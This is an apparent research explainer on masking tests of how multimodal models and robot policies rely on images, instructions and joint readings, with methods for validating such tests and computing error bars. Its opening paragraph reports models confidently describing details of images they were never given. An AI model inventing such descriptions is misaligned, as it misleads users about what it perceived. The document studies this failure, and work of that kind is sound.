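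Without images, the models noted that the image was missing and withheld a conclusion in only 9.2% of answers, although the prompt did ask for an answer. Asadi and colleagues also asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models about images without supplying them, and the models confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time. A model's account of what it saw is therefore poor evidence that it used an image.

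The older findings carry over in part to recent general models, which use images but still get many answers right without them. The 14.5-point figure is approximate, because Han and colleagues counted refusals as wrong and some paired runs used slightly different versions of the input. It is less clear whether the three behaviours in the chest radiograph audit carry over, because that audit included no closed commercial models. The swaps need only a model's answers, so anyone with ordinary access to such a model and a set of labelled images could run them.

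## Do robot policies use their instructions, cameras and joint readings?

Robot policies depend heavily on their cameras, but some complete familiar tasks without an instruction. A policy is the model that chooses a robot's next movements. A vision-language-action model takes camera images, a written instruction such as "put the bowl on the stove", and often readings of the robot's own position, such as its joint angles. It outputs a short sequence of movements. Developers usually start from a pretrained vision-language model and train it further on demonstrations of robots doing tasks.

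Evaluators normally score a policy on whether the robot completes the whole task. Each movement changes what the cameras show next, so masking one input also alters the unmasked inputs, and errors can accumulate. Suppose a task needs 20 correct movements, and masking raises the chance of a mistake that ruins the attempt from 0.1% to 3% per movement. If the mistakes are independent, the success rate falls from 98% to 54%. But the next image may let the policy correct a poor movement.

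The alternative is to run the policy on recorded moments and measure how much masking changes its next movement. This keeps the other inputs fixed, but a large change in one movement doesn't always make an attempt fail, and a small one can make the robot miss an object.

### Blank instructions

Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, which has four suites of ten simulated tasks each for a robot arm. In the Spatial, Object and Long suites, each scene has only one task. In the Goal suite, all ten tasks share one scene, so only the instruction shows which task the robot should do.

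*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on altered versions of these tasks. Rewording the instructions lowered success by 25 points on average, but by only 16 for OpenVLA-OFT, a model with 7 billion weights. The model might have understood the new wording, picked out a few keywords, or made little use of the instruction. The keyword explanation was unlikely because some rewordings had replaced the keywords too. To test whether the model made little use of the instruction, the researchers gave it an empty one. Its success hardly changed on the Object suite and fell substantially only on the Long suite. They suggest that longer tasks force the model to rely more on instructions.

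Later studies report similar results for the Object suite but different results for the Long suite. The table shows success rates without instructions from *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) and *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026). The last row, from *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026), is for a policy trained without instructions. With the right instructions, every other model in the table scored at least 83% on each suite shown.

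| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT (Fang and colleagues) | 83% | 98% | 10% | 85% |
| OpenVLA-OFT (Grant and colleagues) | 58% | 96% | 12% | – |
| π0 (Fang and colleagues) | 28% | 27% | 3% | 16% |
| π0.5 (Fang and colleagues) | 68% | 57% | 10% | 72% |
| π0.5 (Grant and colleagues) | 55% | 32% | 6% | 57% |
| X-VLA (Grant and colleagues) | 48% | 60% | 10% | 28% |
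| GR00T N1.5 (Grant and colleagues) | – | 70% | 0% | 67% |
| Trained without instructions (Lian and colleagues) | 90% | 99.6% | 10% | 86% |

In every row, the lowest score is on the Goal suite. A policy that always did the same one of the ten Goal tasks would succeed 10% of the time, which is close to most of these results. The instruction therefore seems to matter most when the scene alone doesn't determine the task, rather than when the task is long. Fei and colleagues, however, found a large drop only on the Long suite. It is unclear why, since Fang and colleagues also used the published OpenVLA-OFT weights.

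Even when the scene alone shows which task to do, models differ in how well they perform without instructions. Among the models in the table that trained with instructions, success on the Object suite without them ranges from 27% to 98%. Grant and colleagues found that SmolVLA, a much smaller model, fell from 89% to no successes in 500 attempts. The effect can also depend on how a model of the same design was trained. A version of SmolVLA trained for MetaWorld, another simulated benchmark, scored 82% on easy tasks without instructions and 85% with them.

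### Instructions that contradict the scene

Blanking the instruction tests whether a policy can do its task without one. Replacing it with an instruction for a different task tests which input determines what the robot does when the scene and the instruction conflict. The same policy could do the usual task when it has no instruction and a new task when instructed to.

OpenVLA-OFT passed the first test on the Object suite but failed the second. Fei and colleagues kept the scenes but named a different object in the instruction, for example by changing "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", and changed the condition for success to match. Success fell almost to zero. In nearly all the attempts they examined, the robot went for the original object. In one, it picked up the alphabet soup although the instruction named the butter.

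The success rate alone would not have shown this, because a robot might reach for the right object but fail to pick it up. Fang and colleagues therefore wrote 50 new tasks for LIBERO scenes and recorded what the gripper touched as well as which tasks the robot completed.

| Model | Touched the named object | Completed the new task | Completed the original task instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
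| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

π0 and π0.5 touched the named object two or three times as often as they completed the new task, so some of their failures were failures of execution. All three models still did the original task far more often than the new one. When the researchers removed the original object from one group of scenes, average success on the new tasks doubled, from 20% to 40%. Its presence had apparently drawn the robot away from the object in the instruction.

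The two tests can also suggest opposite conclusions about one model. SmolVLA failed every attempt on the Object suite without an instruction, which suggests that it depends completely on language. But when Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) named a different object in these scenes in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, SmolVLA still moved to where the original task would have taken it. Perhaps the model needs a familiar kind of instruction to work at all, but gets its destination from the scene. A blank instruction would then greatly reduce success mainly because it is out of distribution.

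### Instructions as pointers to remembered places

Qing Zhang and colleagues studied six models and recorded where the gripper first closed. When the instruction named a different object, SmolVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA still went to the original task's location. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to where the named object had been during training, even though it was no longer there. These three models used the instruction, but mainly to retrieve a remembered location. Counting only completed tasks would not reveal this difference, because both groups failed.

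The researchers also moved the named object without changing the instruction. Five models almost always went to its old location, but π0.5 reached the object in 42 of 200 attempts. To find out how, the researchers masked two routes by which the instruction can affect π0.5's movements. In the first, information from the instruction passes into the image tokens, which the part of the model that generates movements then reads. In the second, that part reads the instruction directly.

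This test used a stricter count that excluded places the robot might have remembered from other tasks. The intact model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. Masking the route through the image reduced this to 0. Masking the direct route raised it to 64, because that route had been pulling the arm back to the object's old location.

When the direct route was masked in the original scenes, 199 of 200 reaches succeeded. Both routes lead to the same place in those scenes, so someone who tested only familiar scenes would conclude that the direct route hardly matters.

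### Do the studies disagree?

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, report that π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 react strongly to empty instructions. This seems to conflict with the finding that policies can do without them, but the measure is different. Wulff and Cangelosi took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of the Long tasks and changed the instruction in five ways:

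- replacing a word with a synonym
- replacing a word with a more general one, such as "fruit" for "apple"
- reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right"
- naming an object that was not in the scene
- deleting the whole instruction

They measured the error in the predicted movement, then restored the model's normal internal values one layer at a time to find where the changed instruction took effect. Using synonyms or more general words, or naming objects that weren't there, had fairly small effects. Empty instructions had large effects, and reversed directions had even larger ones.

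Deleting the instruction strongly changes π0.5's individual movements on the Long tasks and causes some attempts to fail, but most still succeed. Without instructions, the model completed 57% of these tasks in one study and 72% in the other, compared with 86% and 92% with instructions.

The reversed directions are harder to interpret, because Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original demonstration. If the instruction is "right" and the demonstration goes left, a policy that follows the instruction will have a large error, but so will one that the reversed word merely disrupts. Wulff and Cangelosi acknowledge that the result shows that direction words affect the movement, not that the model understands them. The result is also less certain for π0.5, because their main method estimates the effects with a fast approximation, which agreed closely with a direct test for GR00T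 (a correlation of 0.95) but hardly at all for π0.5 (0.09).

A model can also contain information about the instruction that doesn't control the robot. Grant and colleagues could identify the type of instruction from the models' internal vectors more than 99% of the time. Yet when they added "do not" to the start of the instruction, π0.5 still completed the task in 29 of 30 attempts.

The tasks, the models and the measures therefore contribute to the disagreement. Success on the Goal suite collapses for every model because of the tasks, while most of the spread on the Object suite comes from differences between models. Wulff and Cangelosi's results look so different from the others because of the measure they used. Fei and colleagues' conclusion that almost all models ignore their instructions is fair for OpenVLA-OFT in scenes with one familiar task, but too broad for π0 and π0.5.

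### Training without instructions

To test whether a policy needs instructions to do well on a benchmark, Lian and colleagues trained policies on images alone. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, the policy without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 47.8% for the one with instructions. Success rate alone therefore barely distinguishes the two policies.

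Their explanation uses conditional mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another when a third is already known. For an instruction ℓ, an action a and an image v, it has an upper limit:

I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

Here H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the image is known. If each scene has only one task, this is zero, and the instruction adds no information about what to do beyond what the image gives. If ten tasks are equally common in one scene, as in the Goal suite, the limit is log2 10, or about 3.3 bits. The limit comes from the data, so a better model can't raise it.

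Training a policy without instructions can't establish Lian and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary training produces policies that ignore language. On the Object suite, the policy trained without instructions scored 99.6%, while π0.5, which was trained with them, fell to 32% or 57% when they were blank. The models differ in other ways too, but π0.5 seems to rely on an instruction that the task doesn't require.

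Instructions can matter much more outside the training scenes. Lian and colleagues also trained policies on varied recordings of real robots and tested them in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different. The policy without instructions succeeded almost 0% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the ordinary policy. During training, the policy without instructions had an error of 0.13, and the ordinary one had an error of 0.08. Lian and colleagues call these errors comparable, although the first is about 60% higher. They suspect that the policy without instructions had learned to recognize tasks from details such as lighting, which did not carry over to the simulator.

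Even a high score on the Goal suite is only weak evidence that a policy understands language, because the policy only has to tell the tasks apart. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) replaced each LIBERO instruction with a learned code that the policy looks up by task number, and this policy also reached a high score without reading any text. A newer benchmark, *RoboInF* (2026), gives several instructions for the same physical scene, so a policy can't work out the task from the image alone. It keeps a scene only if an expert can carry out all of the instructions.

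### Masking the cameras

In LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues replaced every camera's picture with a black frame, and the policies' success rate fell to nearly zero. When they blacked out only the third-person camera, which views the whole scene, and kept the wrist camera, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts. The wrist camera gives a close view of the gripper and the object, which is often enough to finish a familiar task.

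Black frames are unlike anything in the training data, so these figures may understate how well the models could do with the wrist camera alone. Fei and colleagues also don't report a test with only the wrist camera blacked out, so the results don't show which camera the models rely on more.

The wrist camera adds little to OpenVLA-OFT's performance under normal conditions, but it helps much more when the third-person camera's viewpoint changes. A version trained without the wrist camera scored 95.3% under normal conditions, compared with 97.1% for the version with both cameras. Changing the third-person camera's viewpoint lowered the scores to 16.8% and 59.7%, respectively.

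Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) reversed the contradictory-instruction test in *LA4VLA* by keeping the instruction and changing the image. They trained a policy on short movements in a single direction, such as lowering an object, and checked whether it moved as instructed. Random movement would match the instruction half the time.

| Image | Moved in the instructed direction |
|---|---|
| The one that belongs with the instruction | 98% |
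| None | 63% |
| Another image of the same scene | 66% |
| An image from a movement in the opposite direction | 35% |

With an image from the opposite movement, the policy went against the instruction about two thirds of the time. This is stronger evidence than the 63% without an image, because the conflicting image is real. Each result comes from 100 cases, giving a standard error of about 5 points, so the 63% is probably better than chance. This suggests the instruction had some influence of its own.

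By itself, the 98% in the first row would have suggested that the policy followed its instructions almost perfectly. Lin and colleagues built this small policy for the test, so it shows what ordinary training can produce, not how released models behave. They then pretrained policies on instructions and movements without images, which improved later performance more than ordinary pretraining did. Combining the two kinds of pretraining worked best.

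### Joint readings

How much a policy relies on readings of its own position can vary greatly between settings. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causality-aware Infer-diagnose-refine Framework*, replaced either the images or the position readings with zeros and measured how far the predicted action moved. They then calculated the images' share of the two effects:

image share = Eimg ÷ ( Eimg + Eprop )

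where Eimg is the average change from masking the images and Eprop is the average change from masking the readings. For X-VLA, the share was 30% on LIBERO and about 93% on simulated tasks with a Google robot. Most of this difference came from the readings. Their effect fell from 1.59 to less than 0.1, while the images' effect rose only from 0.67 to about 1.1. On LIBERO, the other three models tested relied more on images than on readings. The share also changed within an attempt, especially around the moments when the gripper closed or opened.

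These figures measure changes in the policy's actions, not in its success, so a 30% share for the cameras doesn't mean that X-VLA could do most of its work without them. Replacing the joint readings with zeros may also mislead, because the policy may react as if the arm were somewhere else.

Testing whether the readings are useful requires retraining, which Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did in *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* "Proprioceptive state" is the robot's information about its own position, here the pose of the hand and the base and the opening of the gripper. The team trained versions of π0.5 without the readings and with five different ways of supplying them, keeping the training data and the rest of the procedure largely the same.

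On 45 simple kitchen tasks, the version without readings succeeded in 54.6% of attempts and the other five in 55.7% to 57.7%. Only the largest gain, from writing the readings into the text prompt, was clearly distinguishable from zero, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 6.1 points.

The results behind the average varied by type of task. Writing the readings into the prompt raised success by 7.0 points on pick-and-place tasks, but by only 0.8 points on tasks with knobs and switches. Feeding them into the vision-language part as vectors raised success by 6.1 points on tasks with doors, drawers and similar objects, but lowered it by 1.2 points on tasks with knobs and switches.

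On 20 longer tasks with two or three steps each, the best place for the joint readings depended on how many moments they covered. Without the readings, the success rate was 28.4%.

| Where the readings enter | Current moment only | Last eight moments |
|---|---|---|
| The vision-language part | 34.4% | 33.8% |
| The part that generates movements | 28.2% | 39.0% |

A history of eight moments also gives the model more input tokens, which might help by themselves. Zhao and colleagues tested this by repeating the current reading eight times, which gave a success rate of 30.8%, compared with 39.0% for the real history. Most of the gain therefore came from information about how the robot had been moving. Much longer histories, of up to 96 moments, reduced success, particularly on knobs and switches.

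They advise feeding a single reading into the vision-language part and a short history into the part that generates movements. This advice is tentative because most of the comparisons rest on one training run and all of them were in simulation. When they repeated the test with joint angles instead of the hand's pose, feeding eight moments of readings into either part gave nearly the same result, at 35.8% and 36.2%.

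Zhao and colleagues also masked the readings in the finished models, by setting their vectors to zero, and checked whether the readings had moved the predicted action toward the expert's. A score of 1 means the change pointed straight at the expert's action, and 0 means it was unrelated. Readings that enter the part that generates movements scored 0.08 when they covered only the current moment and 0.27 when they covered eight moments. Masking and retraining agree here, because the readings that improved success most when the model trained with them also did more to guide the finished model's movements.

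## How can one check that the measurement itself is right?

Nobody knows how much a real model relies on each input, so masking scores can't be checked directly against the correct answer. Evaluators can instead test the method on a case where they know the answer because they built the data, the model or both. If the method fails there, it deserves little trust elsewhere. Passing is weaker evidence, because real models have complications that the test case may lack.

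### Tests with a built-in answer

The simplest test case is a formula. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (2025) uses several to test a measure based on information theory. Each formula combines two independent inputs with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The same formulas suit masking, because algebra gives the right results. If the evaluator replaces an input with its average, the mean squared change in the output should be:

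| Formula | Mask X1 | Mask X2 | Mask both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = X2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Y = X1 + X2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Y = X1 + 10X2 | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| Y = X1 × X2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, any nonzero value for X1 means the code is wrong. For example, it might be overwriting the wrong component. The same check works on a copy of a real model. If the evaluator sets all the weights applied to one component to zero, masking that component must not change any output.

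This catches programming errors but not the side effects of a mask, because the altered copy can't react to the component at all. A component that is pure noise during training tests for both. If the evaluator replaces each item's noise with noise from another item, the expected drop is exactly zero, whatever the model does with the noise, because the new noise is as unrelated to the answer as the old. A consistent drop points to a mistake, such as test items that were also in the training data. If replacing the noise with zeros causes a drop and replacing it with noise from another item doesn't, the drop is a side effect of using zeros.

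The uninformative part can also change position from one input to the next. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) uses images made of two blocks, a handwritten digit that determines the class and a square patch unrelated to it. The digit is on top in some images and at the bottom in others. An evaluator who tries to mask the patch by masking the top half of every image will remove the digit from about half of them, so the patch will seem to matter. The evaluator has to mask the patch wherever it appears in each image.

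### Planting a cue

Another approach is to add a cue that gives away the answer, such as a watermark, and check that masking it ruins performance. But a model may not use the cue. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on images with informative objects both in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% accuracy on its training data using only the objects at the edge. (This is Yang Zhang, who did not work on the robot studies.)

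Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found the same flaw in an earlier test that used pictures of dogs and birds whose backgrounds always matched the animal. A model trained on those pictures did well when shown either the animal or the background alone, so nobody could say which it should rely on. They fix this by making every clue but one unreliable.

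1. Keep each example's label with probability r, and otherwise switch it to the other class.
2. Add the cue according to the new label, for example a watermark on every positive image.

If a model ignores the watermark, its expected score is at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. With r = 0.5 the limit is 50%, so a clearly higher score is strong evidence that the model uses the watermark. On 200 test images, a model that ignored it would score 60% or more by chance only about 0.3% of the time.

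Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks this way on pairs of similar bird species, with watermarks, blurring and other alterations as cues, and 70% of them scored above 95%. They used these networks to test five methods of making heat maps meant to show which pixels matter. None of the methods consistently put nearly all the weight on the altered region. If masking measures these networks' reliance correctly, covering the altered region should lower accuracy to about 50%, while covering an equal area elsewhere should hardly change it.

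The absence of a watermark is a cue too. If the evaluator restores the original pixels under the watermark, the model classifies every image as negative. Accuracy falls to zero on the positive images and stays the same on the negative ones, so a test on negative images alone would find no reliance.

A good measure should also track how much the model relies on an input. *Hide and Seek* (2026) varies how often a planted shortcut is available, in steps from 0% to 100%, and compares its scores for the real concepts in the images with the classifier's growing preference for the shortcut. The correlations were 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. For models with several modalities, *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?* (2026) describes a simulator in which the label can depend on a source that both modalities share, on a source in only one of them, or on nothing. The shared source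 provides a test case in which the inputs are known to overlap.

The strictest test uses a model designed by hand as well as designed data. Zhang and colleagues set a network's weights so that it counts the pixels of certain colours, reports the most common one, and ignores the very dark grey background. To imitate how a trained network reacts to unfamiliar input, they added channels that respond unpredictably to any colour outside the design. Masking patches of the image identified the relevant pixels well enough to pass their test when the replacement was the background grey, but not when it was black, which looks almost the same to a person. However, their network is a small image model, and they did not build a transformer.

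### Readouts trained to use one region

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, came closer to a realistic model for which the right answer is known. They left DINOv3, a large image encoder, unchanged and trained small networks on top of it, called readouts, to score how well a picture fits a class. A training penalty discouraged each readout from responding to chosen internal features. This way, they trained one chainsaw readout to depend on the saw and another on the wood around it. They then masked regions of the pictures and measured the percentage drop in the class score.

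| Class | Trained to use | Drop with that region masked | Drop with the other region masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | Wood | 75% | Almost none |
| Chainsaw | Saw | 63% | None (the score rises) |
| Church | Trees | 71% | Almost none |
| Church | Church | 31% | Almost none |
| Parachute | Person | 60% | At most 5% |
| Parachute | Canopy | 29% | At most 5% |

Both chainsaw readouts received the same masked pictures through the same encoder. If the drops came mainly from the size or strange look of the mask, they should have been similar for both readouts, but the results were reversed. Fel and colleagues also compared each mask with one of equal area elsewhere in the picture.

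The experiment supports using masking to find which region matters, but it doesn't calibrate the size of the drop. The scores are raw outputs with no natural zero, so adding the same constant to every class's score would change the percentages without changing any prediction. The "known" answer is also uncertain, since a penalty doesn't guarantee that training succeeded. A separate experiment on bird pictures penalized reliance on the background while the encoder was also training. When the penalty stayed fixed on one internal direction, the encoder came to represent the background along another.

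When a model relies on different inputs in different kinds of picture, an average over the whole test set may not describe its behavior on any of them. One golf ball readout was trained to use the tee if there was one and the ball otherwise. In pictures with a tee, masking the tee lowered its score by about 27% and masking the ball lowered it by 7%. In pictures without a tee, it behaved like a readout trained to use the ball.

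### Baselines that expose artefacts

Most evaluators can't rebuild the finished model they are testing, so they need baselines that show what a drop would look like if the method were misleading. *BASED-XAI* (Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues, 2022) adds three baselines to tests that mask a table's columns one after another, starting with those that an explanation method ranks highest.

A model trained on shuffled labels has no useful relation to learn, so its score gives a rough baseline for chance performance. If masking pushes the real model's score below that baseline, lost information can't be the whole explanation. On artificial data, replacing each value with the most distant possible one pushed the score below the baseline before 15% of the columns were masked, while using medians or random draws did not. Staying above the baseline doesn't prove that a replacement is sound, because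 on real data the extreme values did not always push the score below it.

Adding columns of random numbers before training shows how important a useless input can appear. Hameed and colleagues added four, and they advise against reading much into any input that ranks below the highest-ranked random column.

Comparing the ranking with a random one guards against a different mistake, treating any decline in performance as evidence that the ranking is right. Performance eventually falls whatever order the evaluator masks the columns in, so it has to fall faster under the ranking than under a random order. Three components have only six possible orders, so the matched random sets described earlier are a better baseline in that case. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) applies this control to a network's internal channels. Masking channels chosen for their support of the prediction reduced one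 method's test score to about 40% of its original value, while masking the same number of random channels left the score at 99.5% of its original value.

Hameed and colleagues also point to an error specific to tables. A category such as marital status often takes up several columns of zeros and ones. If the evaluator masks these columns separately, the model may receive a person with two marital statuses or none, so the columns need to change together.

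If a model was trained with masks, an evaluator can test directly whether a masked input is still unfamiliar to the model. Madsen and colleagues recorded the range of a model's internal values on validation texts with random masks, then calculated how unusual the values were for each masked test text. Very unusual values are a warning, but ordinary values mean only that this check found no difference, which doesn't prove that the input is familiar.

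### How large is the sampling error?

Even a perfect mask would give a slightly different score on another set of test items. In the earlier example with 1,000 items, masking component B turned 6% of the answers from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, a net drop of 2 points. *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a standard interval for paired results like these:

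drop ± z × (1/n) × √( b + c − (b − c)²/n )

Here n is the number of items, b the number that turned wrong and c the number that turned right. For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. It multiplies the standard error, which measures how much the result typically varies by chance. For B, the standard error is √(100 − 0.4) ÷ 1,000, or about 1 point, so the interval runs from 0.04 to 3.96 points.

If the evaluator treated the two accuracies as coming from different items, the standard error would be 1.8 points and the drop would look like noise. Measuring small effects still requires a large test set. With the same 10% of answers changing, reducing the standard error to a quarter of a point would take about 16,000 items.

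Earlier, the normal approximation and the exact test put the p-value for B's drop on opposite sides of the usual 5% limit. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared such tests in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The exact test was too cautious, with an average false alarm rate of 2% instead of 5%. They recommend a "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed result from the exact two-sided p-value. For B, the mid-p value is 0.046. A result this close to the limit needs more data, whichever test the evaluator prefers.

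Failing to find a drop is not evidence that there is none. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence bounds, which the researcher sets before seeing the results. If the researcher decides that drops under 1 point don't matter, the whole interval must lie between −1 and +1 to support a claim of "no important reliance". B's interval extends outside that range, so it does not support the claim for B.

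### Repeated runs and many comparisons

Results vary between runs when the replacements are random or when a language model answers differently each time. Averaging several runs reduces this variation and can help a great deal, though it doesn't reduce the error from the choice of test items. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang (2025; not the Wang of the encoder study) found that when comparing language models on the same questions, variation in their answers to each question usually added more error than the choice of questions. On a test of 164 programming problems, a difference must be about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison of single runs, but only 2 to 4 points in a paired comparison of averaged runs.

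The extra runs don't count as extra items. Ten random replacements for each of 1,000 questions give 10,000 results, but an evaluator who treated them as independent could make the standard error look up to three times too small. The remedy is to average the ten results for each question first. Questions that share an image or a passage need similar care. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) sets out a correction that adds the covariance between items in the same group. If every image has m questions and their results have a correlation of ρ, the correction multiplies the standard error by

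√( 1 + (m − 1) × ρ )

With five questions per image and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error grows by a factor of 1.7.

One model is enough to support a claim about that model, but a claim about an architecture or a training method needs several training runs, because a different random seed can change what a network relies on. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) reports a study of 16 training configurations in which one run of each gave no direct estimate of run-to-run variation, and only repeated runs provided one. Even with two or three runs, the estimate can be very imprecise. If three models lose 1, 2 and 6 points when the same component is masked, the average loss is 3 points, but the 95% interval runs from about −3.6 to 9.6.

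Testing more components makes a false finding more likely. If a model ignores all of 20 independent components and each test has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers Holm's correction and applies it to every comparison, including any that a researcher might leave out of the report. Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With three tests, it compares the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 3, the next with 0.05 ÷ 2 and the last with 0.05. If one is too large, that test and all later ones fail. B's 0.046 would pass only if both other components had already passed.

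### A protocol for three representations

If a model combines representations of an image, a text and a motion sensor's readings, there are seven ways to mask at least one of them. Each is run once with the average as the replacement and five times with a random draw, which makes 42 masked runs. Two runs with nothing masked bring the total to 44. The checks come first because an error at that stage would make the later runs worthless.

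| Step | What to do | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the question | Name the model, the data and the claim, and set the smallest drop that would matter. Retrain instead if the question is about usefulness. | Using a reliance score to decide what a new model needs |
| 2. Choose the place | Decide whether to mask before or after the projection, and record the vectors that later layers receive. | Masking the wrong thing, or changing the other inputs through normalization |
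| 3. Test the code | Replace each representation with itself, then mask one in a copy of the model that can't read it. Neither should change any output. | Programming errors |
| 4. Repeat the intact run | Score the unmasked model twice. | Blaming the mask for answers that vary anyway |
| 5. Try a known case | Train a small model of the same design with a noise component and a planted cue, if the budget allows. | Side effects of the mask, and a method that misses real reliance |
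| 6. Mask each representation | Use at least two replacements. | A result that depends on the replacement |
| 7. Mask pairs and all three | Compare the joint drops with the single ones, and every score with the chance level. | Missing a backup, or mistaking a reaction to strange input for lost information |
| 8. Control for size | Mask random sets of numbers that match each representation in size or effect. | Mistaking a large intervention for an important input |
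| 9. Estimate the error | Average the repeated draws for each item, group related items, calculate paired intervals and correct for all seven comparisons. | Mistaking chance for reliance |
| 10. Repeat the training | Test several trained models if the claim goes beyond one. | Presenting one seed's habits as a property of the design |
| 11. Report everything | Give the intact, masked and chance accuracies, the paired counts, the replacements, the refusals and every comparison made. | Selective reporting, and scores that nobody can recalculate |
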